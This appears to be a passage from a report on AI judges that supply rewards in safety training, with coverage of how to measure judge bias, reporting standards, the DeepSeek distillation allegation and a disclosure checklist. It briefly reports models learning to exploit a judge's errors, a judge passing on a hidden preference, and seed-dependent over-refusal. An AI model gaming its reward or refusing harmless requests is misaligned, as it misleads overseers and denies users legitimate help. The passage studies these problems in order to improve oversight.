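| Favoritism only | A | 80 | 72 | 75 | 74 |
| | B | 72 | 80 | 75 | 74 |
| Changed behavior only | A | 80 | 78 | 79 | 77 |
| | B | 72 | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| Both | A | 84 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| | B | 72 | 74 | 73 | 71 |
| Shared error | A | 80 | 78 | 79 | 70 |
| | B | 72 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

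Under "favoritism only," each judge prefers the models it trained, and other raters have no preference. The responses must differ in some way, perhaps in style, or the judges could not tell them apart. Under "changed behavior only," every rater prefers the models trained with judge A by 8 points.

When both effects are present, a little algebra can separate them. Let d be the real difference between the models and f the extra credit that each judge gives to the models it trained:

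lead of A's models when judge A rates = d + f

lead of A's models when judge B rates = d − f

In the "both" rows, the leads are 12 and 2 points, so the real difference d is 7 points and the bonus f is 5, assuming both judges are equally biased. If only judge A were biased, the same leads would mean a real difference of 2 points and a bonus of 10. Judge C and the human raters both give a lead of 7 points, which fits equal bias rather than bias in judge A alone.

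In the "shared error" outcome, all three judges prefer A's models, but human reviewers see no difference. The judges may share a preference that people don't have, or the reviewers may have missed a real flaw in B's models. Without human ratings, developers couldn't distinguish this outcome from "changed behavior."

The developer needs several seeds because chance can produce large gaps. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the gap between two judges is

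s × √(2 / number of seeds per judge)

With a standard deviation of 3 points and five seeds per judge, the standard error of the difference between two judges is 1.9 points. A gap of 7 points would be clearly distinguishable from seed noise, but a gap of 3 would not. Refusal rates can vary far more between seeds. In Lee, Moon and colleagues' experiments, Llama's over-refusal differed by about 40 points between two seeds with the same judge. That implies a standard deviation of about 28 points, though two runs give only a crude estimate. With that much variation, five seeds per judge would still leave a standard error of about 18 points.

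A single "acceptable" score can also hide a trade-off, so the developer should report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones, and a short run may end before the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, this took 700 to 1,000 steps.

Researchers check their evaluation judges more often than their training judges. Khursheed and colleagues had judges from other model families relabel samples of 250 to 300 items for four of their main measurements. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, and the comparisons between models came out the same. They did not report a similar check of the two judges that supplied rewards during training.

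### Which reporting standards cover training judges?

Most standards for reporting on AI judges concern evaluation, but the 45 questions in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) explicitly cover judges used in training too. Researchers who fill in the cards state whether they use the judge for data work, training or evaluation. They give its family, version, size, settings and date of access, explain why they chose it, and list the other models and prompts they tested. For judges in continuing use, they also describe plans to maintain or retire the system. Chehbouni and colleagues cite *Constitutional AI*, which refers to "off-the-shelf" models, as an example of missing detail. However, none of the questions covers how the judge is related to the model it trains.

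Other new standards are narrower. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for papers in which a language model evaluates another model's outputs. This could include a judge used in training, though the screening questions don't distinguish training from evaluation. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about evidence for overseeing AI agents, covers only evaluation judges. Anyone who adds a judge to it must report the model family, the prompt version, how much repeated verdicts vary, and how often the judge gives malformed output, disagrees or abstains.

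The standard forms for documenting datasets and models, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and *Model Cards* (2019), are older than AI feedback, but a developer could still name a training judge in a datasheet's account of how the data was labeled or in a model card's description of the training data. The 2025 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes a question about language models that form an important, original or non-standard part of a paper's methods. The question can apply to a judge of either kind, but authors could decide that a routine judge doesn't qualify.

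*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public scorecard for companies, scoring 13 of them on 100 indicators. A company could mention its training judge when reporting its five largest sources of synthetic data and their purposes, the models from which its new model is derived, or the stages and objectives of training, but none of the indicators' short definitions mentions a judge. A judge's labels would rarely be among the five largest sources by volume, because a preference label adds only one bit of information to two existing responses.

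The indicators also cover human-made data in more detail than synthetic data. For data that people create, companies should disclose the instructions they gave, how they paid the workers and where the workers were. For synthetic data, the indicators cover only the source and purpose. A company that replaces human annotators with a judge may therefore have less to disclose. The indicators cover evaluation judges better, because separate ones address whether outsiders have the code and prompts to reproduce a company's evaluations.

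Companies score poorly even on the existing questions. The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Six companies scored zero on the group of indicators that includes derivation from other models: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Releasing a model's weights doesn't ensure disclosure either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

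European rules may cover training judges indirectly. The European Commission's template for summarizing training content has a section where developers name models that generated their synthetic data, and preference labels could count as synthetic data. Developers could also describe the judge in the training-process form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that form is for regulators and companies that build on the model, not the public. Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of that difference to matters such as usage policies.

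US state laws on frontier models focus on risk management and incidents, not on either kind of judge. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask about a training judge, but these duties do not concern the source of preference labels.

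### Why developers may not name their judge

A developer may not know exactly which judge to report. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that companies may update or withdraw proprietary models without notice, and *Reliability without Validity* adds that a hosted model's weights and the software that runs it can both change with no new version number. Developers may also be unable to keep the same settings when they move to a newer judge. Tamba points out that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set the temperature, as older Claude models did.

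A newer model from the same family does not exactly reproduce the old judge's verdicts. In *QUBRIC*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 had high agreement (a kappa of 0.83 on 5,386 verdicts), but Sonnet 4.6 matched human labels less often (81%, against 86% for Sonnet 4).

Developers can prepare for a judge's retirement by saving every verdict along with the judge's full output, so that they still have the labels when the model is no longer available. They can also keep a few hundred fixed pairs and have the judge relabel them every month. If more labels change from month to month than between two runs on the same day, the provider has probably changed something. When a provider announces a retirement date, the developer can compare the old judge with its replacement while both are still available. An open-weight judge avoids the problem, because the developer can keep a copy of the exact model.

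Commercial secrecy is another obstacle to reporting. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that leading laboratories use internal models to generate training data. If a company's judge is one of these models, outsiders would learn little from its name, and publishing the name might reveal an unreleased product. The judge's prompt may also contain unpublished safety rules. The company could still publish the flip rate for each harm category and state whether the judge started from the same checkpoint as the trained model, since neither would reveal the prompt or the data.

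Providers' terms of service may also discourage developers from disclosing their judge. According to Lambert, providers have long prohibited customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Academics and open-model developers in the United States worried about this until some time in 2024, but he reports that no provider has acted against a smaller developer. A judge's verdict is an output, so such a rule might apply even if the new model is never trained on text the judge wrote. A developer who is unsure has a reason not to name the judge, although the Tülu 3 team named GPT-4o.

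Some developers avoid licensing questions by choosing openly licensed judges, as LLM-jp did. Thomson Reuters reports checking that all its AI use is permissively licensed, and mentions using open-weight models as judges during development.

### Did DeepSeek use Claude as a reward model?

In one case, the public learned about a possible training judge from the judge's provider. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and alleged that some were grading tasks with written criteria "that made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning." It said others targeted Claude's reasoning or asked for censorship-safe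 answers to politically sensitive questions.

Anthropic said it had used data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not publish the grading requests or identify a model trained on the verdicts. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The next day, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits and that the online reaction was notably skeptical.

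Lambert accepted that DeepSeek seemed to be experimenting with grading criteria, but expected this to have a negligible effect on its next model. He considered the 150,000 exchanges a small experiment, probably by a small team. He also called it "extremely unlikely" that Claude had scored responses live during reinforcement learning, because the requests came from so many scattered accounts.

A rough calculation supports his doubts about a long live run. In *QUBRIC*, the trained model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the judge checks each response against each criterion in a separate request. A prompt with 13 criteria therefore takes 104 requests. At that rate, 150,000 requests would cover about 1,440 prompts once, but *QUBRIC* trained on 8,000.

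The same number of exchanges would be much more useful as stored labels. *Constitutional AI* used 182,831 AI comparisons to train for harmlessness, not many more than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted. Only some of those exchanges were grading tasks, and Anthropic did not say how many. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek could have labeled a useful preference dataset with Claude, but nothing published shows that it did or that any released model learned from Claude's verdicts.

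### A minimum disclosure list

A table by Khursheed and colleagues is a good model for disclosure. Its 16 rows list every judge in their paper, with its role, the model and where to find the prompt. These include the two judges that supplied training rewards, the models that filtered the training data and the judges that evaluated the results. Readers can easily see that Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied training rewards and later rated how harmful the trained models' answers were. The table isn't mainly about the choice of judge and has no columns for dates of use or settings, so a developer would need to add a few items.

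| What to report | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Every judge and its role in training, filtering or evaluation | On one measure in *ProactBench*, GPT-5.5 led by 25.5 points with a judge from its own family and by 5.0 with Kimi K2.6 |
| The exact version, dates of use and settings | In Tamba's test, a default temperature that nobody had chosen made borderline verdicts change between runs |
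| The full prompt, the rubric and everything else the judge saw | Two prompts for the same judge put DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses at 13.3% and 37.5% in Zhang's study |
| The rule that turns verdicts into pairs or rewards | When Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama, the harm that Jev confidently missed fell with probability rewards and rose with yes-or-no rewards |
| How the judge is related to the trained model and to the models that wrote the responses | In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a judge passed on a hidden preference only when it was a copy of the trained model |
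| How often the judge refused, gave an invalid answer or had a request blocked | The provider of Khursheed and colleagues' harm judge blocked some responses, and they had to use another judge for those |
| The flip rate under a judge from another family, by harm category and direction | Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges disagreed on 8% of safety labels for violence and 26% for regulated advice |
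| Results for each seed if the developer trained models with another judge, or a statement that it did not | When Lee, Moon and colleagues trained Llama with WildGuard, two seeds produced over-refusal rates of 59.1% and 19.6% |
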